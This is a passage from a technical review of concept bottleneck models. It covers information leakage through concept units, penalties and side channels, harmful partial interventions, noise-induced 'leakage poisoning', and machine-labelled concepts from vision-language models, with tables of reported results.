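where E is the average over the data and the noise. The first distribution, p(z_j | x), comes straight from the encoder. The second is hard to calculate, because it describes the unit's values over all possible images that share a concept value. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution q(z_j | c_j) of their own choosing. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits the expression into two parts:

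I(z_j; x | c_j) = E[ KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ) ] − E[ KL( p(z_j | c_j) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ) ]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it is never negative. Dropping the second part can therefore only make the right-hand side larger, which leaves an upper bound:

I(z_j; x | c_j) ≤ E[ KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ) ]

Pushing the bound down limits the leakage. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with variance 1, and q is centred on a target m(c_j), the divergence reduces to half the squared distance between their centres. The training loss for each example becomes

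L_Y + λ L_C + γ Σ_j ( g_j(x) − m(c_j) )²

The sum runs over the concepts, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for yes and −3 for no. Every knee with a spur should then produce the same value, 3, whether or not it has the unlabelled finding. The noise also helps by masking small differences, such as between 0.98 and 0.99. To correct a concept, a person enters its target value.

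The table shows the penalty's effect on two datasets. On CUB, the models had concept labels for 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes, and the leaked share covers the other 15 groups.

| Model | MPI3D: leaked share | MPI3D: task accuracy | CUB: leaked share | CUB: concept accuracy | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 96.3% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 96.3% | 78.3% |
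| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 96.1% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |

On the CUB bird dataset, a weak or medium penalty leaves accuracy essentially unchanged, while the strong one lowers it by about four percentage points. Concept accuracy also drops slightly under the strong penalty, so reduced leakage may not explain the whole loss. The reduction in leakage is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about one percentage point. The leaked share was unlikely to be large on CUB, since a dozen groups of species-level attributes already carry much of the information in the remaining ones.

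The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs for which pretrained models supplied the concept labels. Even the strong penalty reduced the leaked share only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to remove all the extra information when images vary a lot.

### Why accuracy collapsed on MPI3D

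The fall from 99.9% to 24.9% follows from how Almudévar and colleagues set up the task. The model has to name the object's shape. Its concepts are the object's colour and size, the height of the camera and the colour of the background, none of which is obviously connected with shape. The researchers deleted pictures until each combination of these concepts with the object's horizontal position occurred with only one shape. Someone who knows the concepts and the horizontal position can always work out the shape, but the concepts alone give little information about it.

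An ordinary CBM with 99.9% accuracy on this task can't be getting its answers from the concepts. Its units must also carry the horizontal position or, more simply, the shape itself, which is visible in the picture. Leaking the shape would explain how a leaked share of only 28.1% can support nearly perfect answers, because the shape narrows down the position without fixing it. It would also explain why the weak penalty still left 92.7% accuracy with a leaked share of 10.7%, since a small measured leak can contain most of the information needed to answer.

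The strong penalty removes the leak, and 24.9% is roughly the accuracy possible from the concepts alone. The autoregressive model supports this reading, since its label predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts and it reached 24.2%. Every model in the comparison predicted the concepts perfectly, so poor concept prediction doesn't explain the low accuracy. Accuracy fell by 75 points because the listed concepts have little to do with shape, which the ordinary CBM's accuracy had hidden.

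Almudévar and colleagues also simulated corrections. On MPI3D, corrections changed little in any model, as expected with such uninformative concepts. On CUB and CIFAR-10, where corrections could make an ordinary CBM worse, minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty gained the most, particularly when some concepts remained uncorrected. On a set of animal photographs where the ordinary CBM's leaked share was only 1.4%, all the methods responded to corrections almost identically. This pattern fits the idea that leakage interferes with corrections. But the minimal CBMs also have a known target value for each correction, while the ordinary ones used the percentile rule, so part of their advantage may come from better correction values.

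### Penalising everything that comes from the input

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a broader penalty, which applies to all the information the concept layer holds about the input. In this report's notation, one version adds β I(x; ĉ) to the ordinary losses, where β sets the penalty's strength and I(x; ĉ) is the mutual information, calculated by a separate estimator. The other version replaces that term with an approximation based on entropies. Both can be added to existing kinds of CBM.

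The total that this penalty targets has two parts:

I(x; ĉ) = I(c; ĉ) + I(x; ĉ | c)

The first part is legitimate information about the true concepts, and the second is leakage. In the knee example, each is one bit. The penalty discourages both, but the concept loss favours keeping the first part, and the loss on the answer favours keeping any leakage that helps predict the grade. This method should therefore remove irrelevant detail more effectively than useful hidden information such as u.

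The accuracy results fit that expectation, since the penalty usually raised accuracy on CUB. For a soft joint CBM, species accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and the oracle impurity score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. An independently trained hard CBM had a lower impurity score to begin with, and it fell only from 3.77 to about 3.6. On the animal photographs, accuracy hardly changed. With the penalty, accuracy on CUB rose steadily as simulated users corrected more groups of concepts, whereas the soft joint model without it lost accuracy partway through.

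It is less clear why the method works. The penalty is meant to reduce how much information the concept layer holds about the input, but when the researchers estimated this, ordinary CBMs held less than the versions with the penalty. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress too much and discard useful features. That may be right, but then the lower impurity of the penalised versions can't come simply from letting less information through. The researchers also tried six values of β and found no clear pattern, which makes it harder to credit the penalty itself with the improvement.

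Missing concepts largely undo the penalty's benefit. When the researchers removed the half of the CUB concepts that best predicted the species, the soft joint CBM's impurity score rose from 4.69 to 16.29 without the penalty, and from about 2.0 to about 13.3 with it. The less the named concepts help predict the answer, the more a model gains by encoding other useful information in their units. Some researchers argue that the model should keep part of that information.

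## What happens when the labelled concepts do not cover the task

If a knee's severity depends on a finding that nobody labelled, a model that uses only the labelled concepts can't grade the knee accurately, however well it detects those concepts. The model's designer can accept the lower accuracy or give the label predictor f another source of information. Many recent models add such a source, and researchers disagree about how it affects corrections.

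### Complete and incomplete concept lists

A concept list is complete for a task if

I(y; x | c) ≈ 0

Someone who knows every concept would then learn almost nothing more about the answer from the image. Uncertainty that remains even after seeing the image doesn't make the list incomplete. In the earlier knee example, where severity is 2a + u and only the spur a is labelled, the list is incomplete by one bit, because the x-ray also shows whether u is present.

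Few real concept lists are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that labels are expensive and that designers can't easily foresee every concept a later task will need. For example, a list without "scales" makes it hard to recognise reptiles. Pretrained models can propose the concepts instead, but CBMs built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Lists from human experts can also be incomplete. Shin and colleagues found that many answers on skin-disease images stayed wrong even after every concept was corrected.

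The usual version of CUB is complete because Koh and colleagues gave each species its own fixed list of attributes. Researchers therefore delete some attributes to study incompleteness on it.

### Giving the model a second source of information

A side channel carries information to f without passing it through the named concepts. The answer is then ŷ = f(ĉ, z), where z is that information.

The simplest version is the hybrid CBM, which Mahinpei and colleagues tested in 2021. It adds unnamed units to the concept layer and trains them only through the loss on the answer. In the knee example, an unnamed unit could learn u, and f could then compute 2a + u exactly. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) also combines named and unnamed units, because the number of labelled concepts otherwise limits the layer's size.

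*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) starts from a network that is already trained. It first fits the concept predictions and a linear f, and then freezes both. A second linear predictor r, which reads the network's internal representation h(x), learns to make up for whatever the concepts miss:

ŷ = f(ĉ) + r(h(x))

A user can drop r to see how accurate the model is with the concepts alone. Adding r doesn't make the model respond more strongly to corrections, though, because a correction changes only f's score. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested this design on tasks where post-hoc models responded poorly to corrections. Adding r slightly improved their performance but didn't significantly change the steepness of their intervention curves.

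A side channel can also help designers find missing concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an incremental method that first learns directions carrying the missing information, then tries to match them with additional concepts people can understand.

### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each named concept more room instead of adding unnamed units. Their model computes two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each concept. One vector, v_i⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, v_i⁻, represents it as absent. A small scoring function reads both and gives the probability p̂_i that the concept is present. The label predictor receives a mixture:

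ĉ_i = p̂_i v_i⁺ + (1 − p̂_i) v_i⁻

If the model gives a bone spur a probability of 0.1, f receives 0.1 times the "present" vector plus 0.9 times the "absent" vector. If a radiologist marks the spur as present, p̂_i becomes 1 and f receives the whole "present" vector. The model computes both vectors from the x-ray, so both can contain information about u, and the correction doesn't remove it.

Training also includes random corrections, which replace each concept's p̂_i with its true label with probability 0.25. When a concept is corrected, the loss on the answer trains only the vector for its true state. The corrections also train the label predictor on partly corrected lists. Corrections at test time had significantly less effect on models trained without these random corrections. A hybrid CBM with an equally large concept layer was also accurate, but correcting its concepts had little effect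 on its accuracy.

The vectors carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", the photographs formed one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without them. Within each cluster, birds of the same species tended to lie close together. This may explain why the model could tolerate a few wrong corrections, since even the wrong vector contains information about the bird.

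In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained each model once with all the concepts and once with a random selection of them, a quarter for the birds and a tenth for a set of animal photographs. The figures below are task accuracies without corrections.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
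| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain CBM, joint training | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 48.9% | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.8% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

With three quarters of the bird concepts removed, the plain CBM scored about 14 percentage points lower, while the hybrid, residual and embedding models scored at most 2.3 points lower.

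A model can be accurate with a short list of concepts without using them well. The post-hoc model with a residual classified 70.7% of the birds correctly, but its concept predictions had an average ROC-AUC of only 61.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Without the residual, its accuracy was 48.9%, so information outside the named concepts accounted for much of its performance.

### Measuring how much a model relies on its side channel

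Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a direct test. They run the model normally, then again with the side channel switched off by replacing z with values that don't depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree, so a score of 100% means the side channel never changes the prediction.

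Leading models scored low when trained only for accuracy. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two modes, which made the models rely more on their concepts and respond better to corrections. The penalty limits how much the side channel can contribute, so designers have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

Such a test is still needed when the label predictor f is readable. If f is linear and one unnamed unit already contains the answer, a person could see from the weights exactly how f computes the answer, but the named concepts would play no part in it.

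A model can also depend on its side channel even when its concept list is complete. Suppose the answer is a XOR b and both bits have labels. A linear f can't compute XOR from the two bits, so a model with a linear f needs the side channel to be accurate. Adding concepts wouldn't fix this, but a more flexible f would.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, the first author of the paper on concept embedding models, argues that incomplete lists make some leakage necessary. If I(y; x | c) is well above zero, the concepts lack information that the model needs, and a representation containing only the concepts lacks it too. Removing all leakage therefore guarantees a loss of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid CBM with unnamed units z, they are

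sufficiency: I(y; z | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

localisation: I(y; ĉ_i | z, ĉ_−i) ≈ I(y; c_i | c_−i)

where the subscript −i means all the concepts except i. Sufficiency means that the unnamed units hold everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the named concepts. Localisation means that each named unit contributes as much information about the answer as its true concept does, so this information sits where a person can correct it.

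In the knee example, a hybrid model with ĉ = a and z = u meets both conditions exactly, since each of the four quantities is one bit. Correcting the spur doesn't change u, unlike in the earlier model that encoded both findings in a single unit. If the unnamed unit z held the whole grade, sufficiency would still hold, but localisation would fail. The spur unit would add nothing to what z already contains, so f could compute the grade from z alone.

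The intervention loss, which is the loss on the answer after every labelled concept has its true value, encourages sufficiency. At that point f receives c and z. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the lowest average loss that any f can reach is

H(y | c, z) = H(y | c) − I(y; z | c)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which must be high for sufficiency. The proof assumes that f is flexible enough and that a correction replaces the concept's part of the representation exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga has no similar proof for localisation and relies instead on the hypothesis that networks prefer simple solutions.

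The main evidence comes from the hybrid CBM mentioned earlier, which has 22 labelled bird attributes and 500 unnamed units. Trained with the intervention loss, it predicted species with 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained CBM with very little leakage. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with average ROC-AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid model also had a significantly larger area under its intervention curve. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, so it was still using information beyond the labelled concepts.

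The accuracy gap would have been smaller against a jointly trained CBM, which reached 56.5% on a similar task in the table above. The intervention curve is harder to dismiss than the accuracy gap, and the intervention loss improved the curve without making the model less accurate.

The loss was not enough on its own for a harder dataset, which has 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 pictures of each. With so few pictures, the unnamed units can memorise the training set. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore also trained models with a random 75% of the unnamed units switched off at each training step, to make f rely more on the concepts.

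One objection to leakage is that people can no longer tell from the concepts how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. This isn't quite right, because a CBM without leakage computes its answer entirely from the listed concepts, even if the answer is often wrong. But a partial explanation of a correct answer may still be more useful than a full explanation of a wrong one. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that experts sometimes explain their reasoning only partially.

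### A correct value that makes the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote a reply to this position, which appeared in October 2026. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

A positive value means true information has made the model worse. This harm can provably be arbitrarily large, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

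Their proof constructs a model in which the unnamed unit makes sense only in combination with the encoder's own prediction. In terms of knees, let c be a labelled finding and u an unlabelled one, each present in half of all knees, independently of the other. The severity is y = c + 10u. The encoder's prediction ĉ is wrong in 1% of knees, at random, and the unnamed unit holds

z = ĉ XOR u

The label predictor recovers u by combining the two units again:

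f(ĉ, z) = ĉ + 10 × (ĉ XOR z) = ĉ + 10u

The model therefore always gets u right, and a mistake about c changes the answer by only one point. The table shows what happens for the 1% of knees where the encoder is wrong.

| Labelled c, unlabelled u | True severity | Predicted ĉ | Unnamed unit z | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
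| 0, 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1, 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Because f uses ĉ to decode z, correcting ĉ makes f compute the wrong value for u. The error rises from one point to ten. Across all knees, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.

Localisation holds exactly in this model. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits, because someone who knows c and z can work out u in 99% of knees. More generally, if the encoder's error rate is p and the unlabelled finding has weight b (10 here), the harm is (b² − 1)p. Verghese and colleagues get the general result by first making p small enough to bring the shortfall in sufficiency as close to zero as they like, and then making b large enough to make the harm as large as they like.

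A better label predictor wouldn't fix this model. After the correction, f no longer receives the original ĉ, so it has no information about which knees the encoder got wrong. Even the best possible f would have a mean squared error of about 0.99 on the corrected inputs.

If b stays fixed, the harm in the theorem shrinks towards zero as sufficiency improves, so extreme harm requires an unlabelled finding with an enormous effect on the answer. The intervention loss would also penalise this model, because its error is high when c has its true value, whereas a model with z = u would have no error there. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it is not a counterexample to training with the intervention loss.

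### Why correcting some concepts can hurt when correcting all of them helps

The intervention loss has a different weakness, which is that it measures the error only after every labelled concept has been set to its true value. In practice, a radiologist may correct only three of 50 concepts. Ordinary training uses lists of predicted concepts and the intervention loss uses lists of true ones, so f may never have been trained on a partly corrected list that mixes the two.

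One source of trouble is correcting an error that had been cancelling out another. The earlier knee model, for example, graded every knee correctly until someone corrected only one of its two concepts.

Suppose the grade is the sum of two concepts, and let e₁ and e₂ be the encoder's errors on them. The squared error is (e₁ + e₂)² before any correction and e₂² after someone corrects the first concept. That correction therefore does harm on average if

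average of (e₁² + 2e₁e₂) < 0

which can happen only if the two errors tend to have opposite signs. The loss on the answer tolerates such errors because it depends only on their sum.

The unnamed units, z, can also learn to offset the encoder's usual mistakes, and nobody can correct those units. Even correcting every named concept can then do harm, because the offset remains after the mistakes are gone. This helps explain why incomplete concept lists make matters worse, since the model then tends to rely more on z.

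Verghese and colleagues measured this kind of harm on CUB, using each photograph's own attribute labels instead of the species-level ones. They chose 80 different lists of 50 attributes and trained three hybrid CBMs on each list. They then corrected each model's attributes one at a time, using the same 512 random orders for every model. They counted an order as harmful for a model if the average test loss rose above its starting value at any step before the last.

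Correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.0198 without the intervention loss and lowered it by 0.0019 with it. Even with the intervention loss, 91.2% of the paths contained a harmful intermediate state. Attribute lists that left more of the species information unexplained generally led to more harm, both during correction and after all attributes had been corrected.

Verghese and colleagues then added a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

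L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

Here S is a random set of concepts that already have their true values, and i is the next one to correct. If correcting i helps or changes nothing, the penalty is zero. Training can't check every possible step, so it samples a few for each batch of images, from the first correction to the last. The penalty adjusts f and the unnamed units but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the encoder might reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately.

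The intervention loss makes the model accurate once every labelled concept is set to its true value, while the monotonic loss discourages corrections that make the prediction worse along the way. Training with both cut the share of harmful paths from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy was about 78% under all three kinds of training. In simulations with five labelled concepts, where Verghese and colleagues could check all 120 possible correction orders, the monotonic loss alone prevented harm after full correction less effectively than the intervention loss.

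The harm behind the 91.2% figure was small on average. A path counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any step. The worst rise averaged 0.0054, which corresponds to a drop of about half a percent in the probability that the model typically gives to the correct species. Predictions for some individual birds may have worsened more, but Verghese and colleagues don't report how many correct answers became wrong along the way.

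These models also gained very little from corrections. Supplying 50 true values lowered the loss by only 0.0019, and a nearly flat intervention curve can easily rise slightly above its starting point. Verghese and colleagues gave the intervention loss a weight of 1, while Espinosa Zarlenga used 5 for the hybrid model that responded strongly. The attribute labels for individual photographs are also noisier than the species-level ones, so some corrections may have been wrong.

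The two sets of results are compatible. Espinosa Zarlenga showed that a model can use a lot of unnamed information and still benefit greatly from corrections. Verghese and colleagues showed that neither the two conditions nor the intervention loss guarantees that each correction helps. They also found that the intervention loss made concept predictions slightly less accurate, which hadn't happened in the earlier experiment. The mean squared error of these predictions rose from 0.141 to 0.156, and the monotonic loss reduced it only to 0.146.

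### When leaked information comes from an unfamiliar image

All these experiments tested models on images similar to the ones they were trained on. When an x-ray is blurred or noisy, the degradation can affect the hidden information as well as the concept predictions. The radiologist may still be able to see the bone spur and correct the model's prediction for it, but she can't correct the hidden information, because the units that carry it are unnamed.

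Suppose a hybrid knee model computes 2a + z, where z normally equals u, and noise shifts z by δ. After the radiologist corrects the spur, the squared error is δ². A model without a side channel would predict 2a + 0.5 and have a squared error of 0.25, however noisy the x-ray. The side channel therefore helps only when the noise shifts z by less than half a grade.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named this effect leakage poisoning in 2025. They added random black and white specks to test photographs, corrupting at most 10% of each image, and then corrected the concepts. In a plain CBM, a correction replaces the predicted concept value with a constant such as 0 or 1. Once every concept was corrected, f received the same input for clean and noisy photographs and was equally accurate on both. In a concept embedding model, a correction switches to another vector computed from the noisy image.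 Even with every concept corrected, accuracy stayed well below that on clean photographs.

One proposed minimum standard for corrections on unfamiliar inputs is that, after a person supplies the true values of some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those values. If it is less accurate, ignoring the image and using only the supplied values would give better predictions.

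Their own model, MixCEM, tries to use leaked information only when the image looks familiar. It has a fixed "present" vector and a fixed "absent" vector for each concept, which are the same for every image, and adds an image-specific adjustment to each. For the "present" vector, this gives

v_i⁺ = fixed_i⁺ + (1 − H(p̂_i)) × r_i⁺(x)

where r_i⁺(x) is the adjustment and H(p̂_i) is the model's uncertainty about the concept in bits. The uncertainty is 1 when the probability is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. At a probability of 0.99, the adjustment keeps about 92% of its strength, and at 0.9 it keeps about 53%. The method relies on the observation that concept predictions become much less certain on noisy images. Training also penalises wrong answers when f receives only the fixed vectors for the true concepts, so the model learns to manage without the adjustments.

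Of the models designed to cope with incomplete concept lists, only MixCEM usually met the standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, on a set of celebrity faces, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to unreliable concept labels. On the animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, its accuracy after corrections exceeded that of an ordinary concept embedding model by up to about 48%.

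MixCEM also did better when the test images lacked a misleading background that had been present in training. When the concept list was short and every concept was corrected, its accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of a concept embedding model trained with a loss designed to make corrections more effective.

Noise can still greatly reduce its accuracy, however. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy before corrections from about 75% to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for a concept embedding model. Corrections didn't always restore the accuracy it had on clean images. The safeguard also depends on the encoder becoming uncertain when an image is unfamiliar. If the encoder is confident but wrong, the image-specific adjustment stays close to full strength. If the noise also hides a concept from the radiologist, she can't correct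 it, so the poisoned information may still reach f.

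## Replacing human labels with vision-language models or discovered concepts

Human concept labels are expensive, and most tasks have none. Many designers now use pretrained models to label concepts instead, usually a vision-language model, which has learned from images paired with text and can estimate how well a phrase fits a picture. This makes it practical to label thousands of concepts. But a person who corrects "striped chest" goes by the phrase's ordinary meaning, which may differ from what the label predictor f learned from the model's scores for that phrase.

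### From class names to a trained model

The usual pipeline, which Debole and colleagues describe in their comparison of such models, has four steps:

1. A large language model receives the name of each class and lists features that would help someone recognise it.
2. A vision-language model goes through the training images and gives each one a score or a label for every concept on the list.
3. The encoder g learns to reproduce those scores or labels.
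4. With g fixed, a linear f learns to predict the answer from g's outputs. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, so each answer depends on fewer concepts.

Steps 3 and 4 are sequential training with machine labels in place of human ones.

The first step, listing the concepts, can produce some that don't fit the images. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud caw" in published concept lists for the bird photographs of CUB. A photograph can't show a caw, but f can still give the unit for that concept a weight.

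### Similarity scores and yes-or-no labels

Many of these systems get their scores from CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained to make the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. A concept's score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the image and the concept's phrase.

Label-free CBMs train a separate encoder to reproduce these scores, so CLIP isn't needed after training. LaBo ("language in a bottle") skips step 3 and passes CLIP's scores straight to f. Post-hoc CBMs can do the same or learn each concept from example images.

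A similarity score is awkward to correct because a radiologist who sees a bone spur can say yes but has no natural way to turn that into a cosine. The score can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. When Debole and colleagues trained CLIP-based models on computer-generated scenes, the unit for "green object" also carried information about green and lime floors and walls. Someone who entered "no" for a red ball on a green floor would be right about the ball but would also change the information f receives about the floor.

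*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses yes-or-no labels instead. They come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the image regions that match it. A concept gets a "yes" if at least one box has a high enough confidence score. The method drops concepts that never get a box, which should remove sounds and other invisible properties, although "a loud caw" survived. It also trains the encoder on crops of single boxes, labelled with only that box's concept, so that the encoder learns to use the relevant part of the image.

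These labels still depend on the class. The detector searches each image only for the concepts the language model listed for that image's class. If the list for a species omits black wings, every photograph of that species gets a "no" for black wings, even if it shows them. A person who later enters a truthful "yes" would give f evidence against the correct species.

### Features first, names afterwards

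Discover-then-name models find concepts first and name them afterwards. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each CLIP embedding into a long list of features and learns to reconstruct the embedding from them. Only a few features are active at once. Each feature has a direction in CLIP's space, and the system names it after the word whose embedding is closest to that direction. A linear f then learns to predict the answer from the named features.

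*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026) applies a similar idea to the classifier that a designer wants to understand. The autoencoder extracts features from that classifier's internal representation. A language model that can read images then names the features and labels a selected set of images with them. De Santis reports higher accuracy and better concept predictions than earlier CBMs that use equally few concepts.

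Naming features after finding them resembles the thought experiment in which a radiologist turns one knob at a time and watches which unit responds, except that searching for the nearest word involves no such test. The search returns the best match in a dictionary even if the feature mixes several properties or tracks something that has no name. A person who sees such a feature labelled "spur" knows which value to enter, but she can't be sure that the feature stands for spurs in f.

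Debole and colleagues left discover-then-name models out of their comparison because a designer can't fix the vocabulary in advance. Without a fixed vocabulary, there are no human labels to check the units against.

### How well the machines label

Debole and colleagues tested the models they included on three datasets with human or otherwise known concept labels. Shapes3d has 42 concepts and contains the computer-generated scenes from the red-pill task described earlier. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, and the task is to predict gender from 39 attributes such as "wearing lipstick". CUB has its usual 112 attributes. Every model received the same list of concepts, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results.

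They first compared the machine labels with the reference labels. The table lists precision, which falls when the machine labels contain false alarms, and then recall, which falls when they miss concepts. LLaVA is a small vision-language model that answers questions about pictures.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
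| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst on Shapes3d, whose concepts are plain colours, shapes and sizes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes look too different from the labelling models' training images. The CLIP figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used some of the reference labels to decide which scores counted as a "yes".

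The bird results may overstate how well the other two labellers perform. The question template that Debole and colleagues gave LLaVA begins by naming the image's class. A model given the species name can answer from general information about that species without detecting the attribute in the photograph, and such answers fit CUB's species-level labels well.

### What the models learned from those labels

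Debole and colleagues then trained five kinds of model and measured their concepts in four ways. The concept score measures how well each unit separates images with the concept from images without it. The other three measures, leakage, disentanglement and impurity, concern what other information the units contain.

To measure leakage, they sorted the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the answer. They then trained two simple classifiers to predict the answer from the first m concepts, one using the model's outputs and one using the true values, and repeated this for every m up to k:

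leakage = average over m of max(0, F_model(m) − F_true(m)) / (1 − average over m of F_true(m))

F is the classifier's F1 score. Leakage is above zero if the model's outputs predict the answer better than the true concepts do for at least some values of m.

For disentanglement, they trained another model to predict the true concepts from the units and measured how much each unit contributed to each prediction. A score of 1 means each unit helps predict only one concept, and 0 means it helps predict all of them equally. The swapped knee model from earlier would score 1, so this measure doesn't test whether the names are right. The last measure is the oracle impurity score described earlier, where lower is better.

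| Dataset and model | Task score | Concept score | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3d:** CBM, reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| **CelebA:** CBM, reference labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
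| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| **CUB:** CBM, reference labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
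| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On CelebA, every machine-labelled model predicted gender at least as well as the CBM with human labels, but their concepts were much worse. On CUB, the label-free CBM was only one point behind the human-labelled CBM on species, but its concept score was 0.25, compared with 0.91. VLG-CBM did much better than the other machine-labelled models on the bird concepts, as the quality of its labels would suggest.

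The concept scores in the table are useful for comparing models with one another, but not with chance. A score of 0.31 doesn't mean that the units were worse than guessing. In a later paper, the same group reports a ROC-AUC of 0.72 on Shapes3d for what appears to be the same LaBo model, where guessing would give 0.5.

Low leakage can also be a bad sign. VLG-CBM leaked little on Shapes3d, but its units carried too little information to answer the question. The leakage of 0.99 on CelebA might come from the labelling. If the questions put to LLaVA named the person's gender, as the template suggests, its answers about lipstick and beards could reflect the stated gender more than the face.

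Each model had five training runs per dataset, giving 75 trained models. Task accuracy was a poor guide to concept quality, since it rose with the concept score on Shapes3d but fell with it on CelebA. The abstract also describes concept accuracy and concept quality as not strongly correlated, which is harder to reconcile with the results, because across the 75 models the concept score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. Only leakage was unrelated to the other two quality measures.

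The rank correlation between task accuracy and leakage was 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB alone. Debole and colleagues conclude that leaked information can raise task accuracy. That is plausible, but the leakage measure makes some correlation likely, because units that predict the answer well tend to score higher on it. The CUB figure also comes from only five kinds of model, four of which had almost no leakage.

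### High accuracy from random concepts

How can a model be accurate when its concepts are so poor? Srivastava and colleagues proved that a linear f can work well even with random concepts. Let h(x) be the d numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image, and let each of k concept units be a random weighted sum of them, with no training at all. Take any linear classifier that works directly on h(x), with weights w. The best linear f on the random units can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

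v × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

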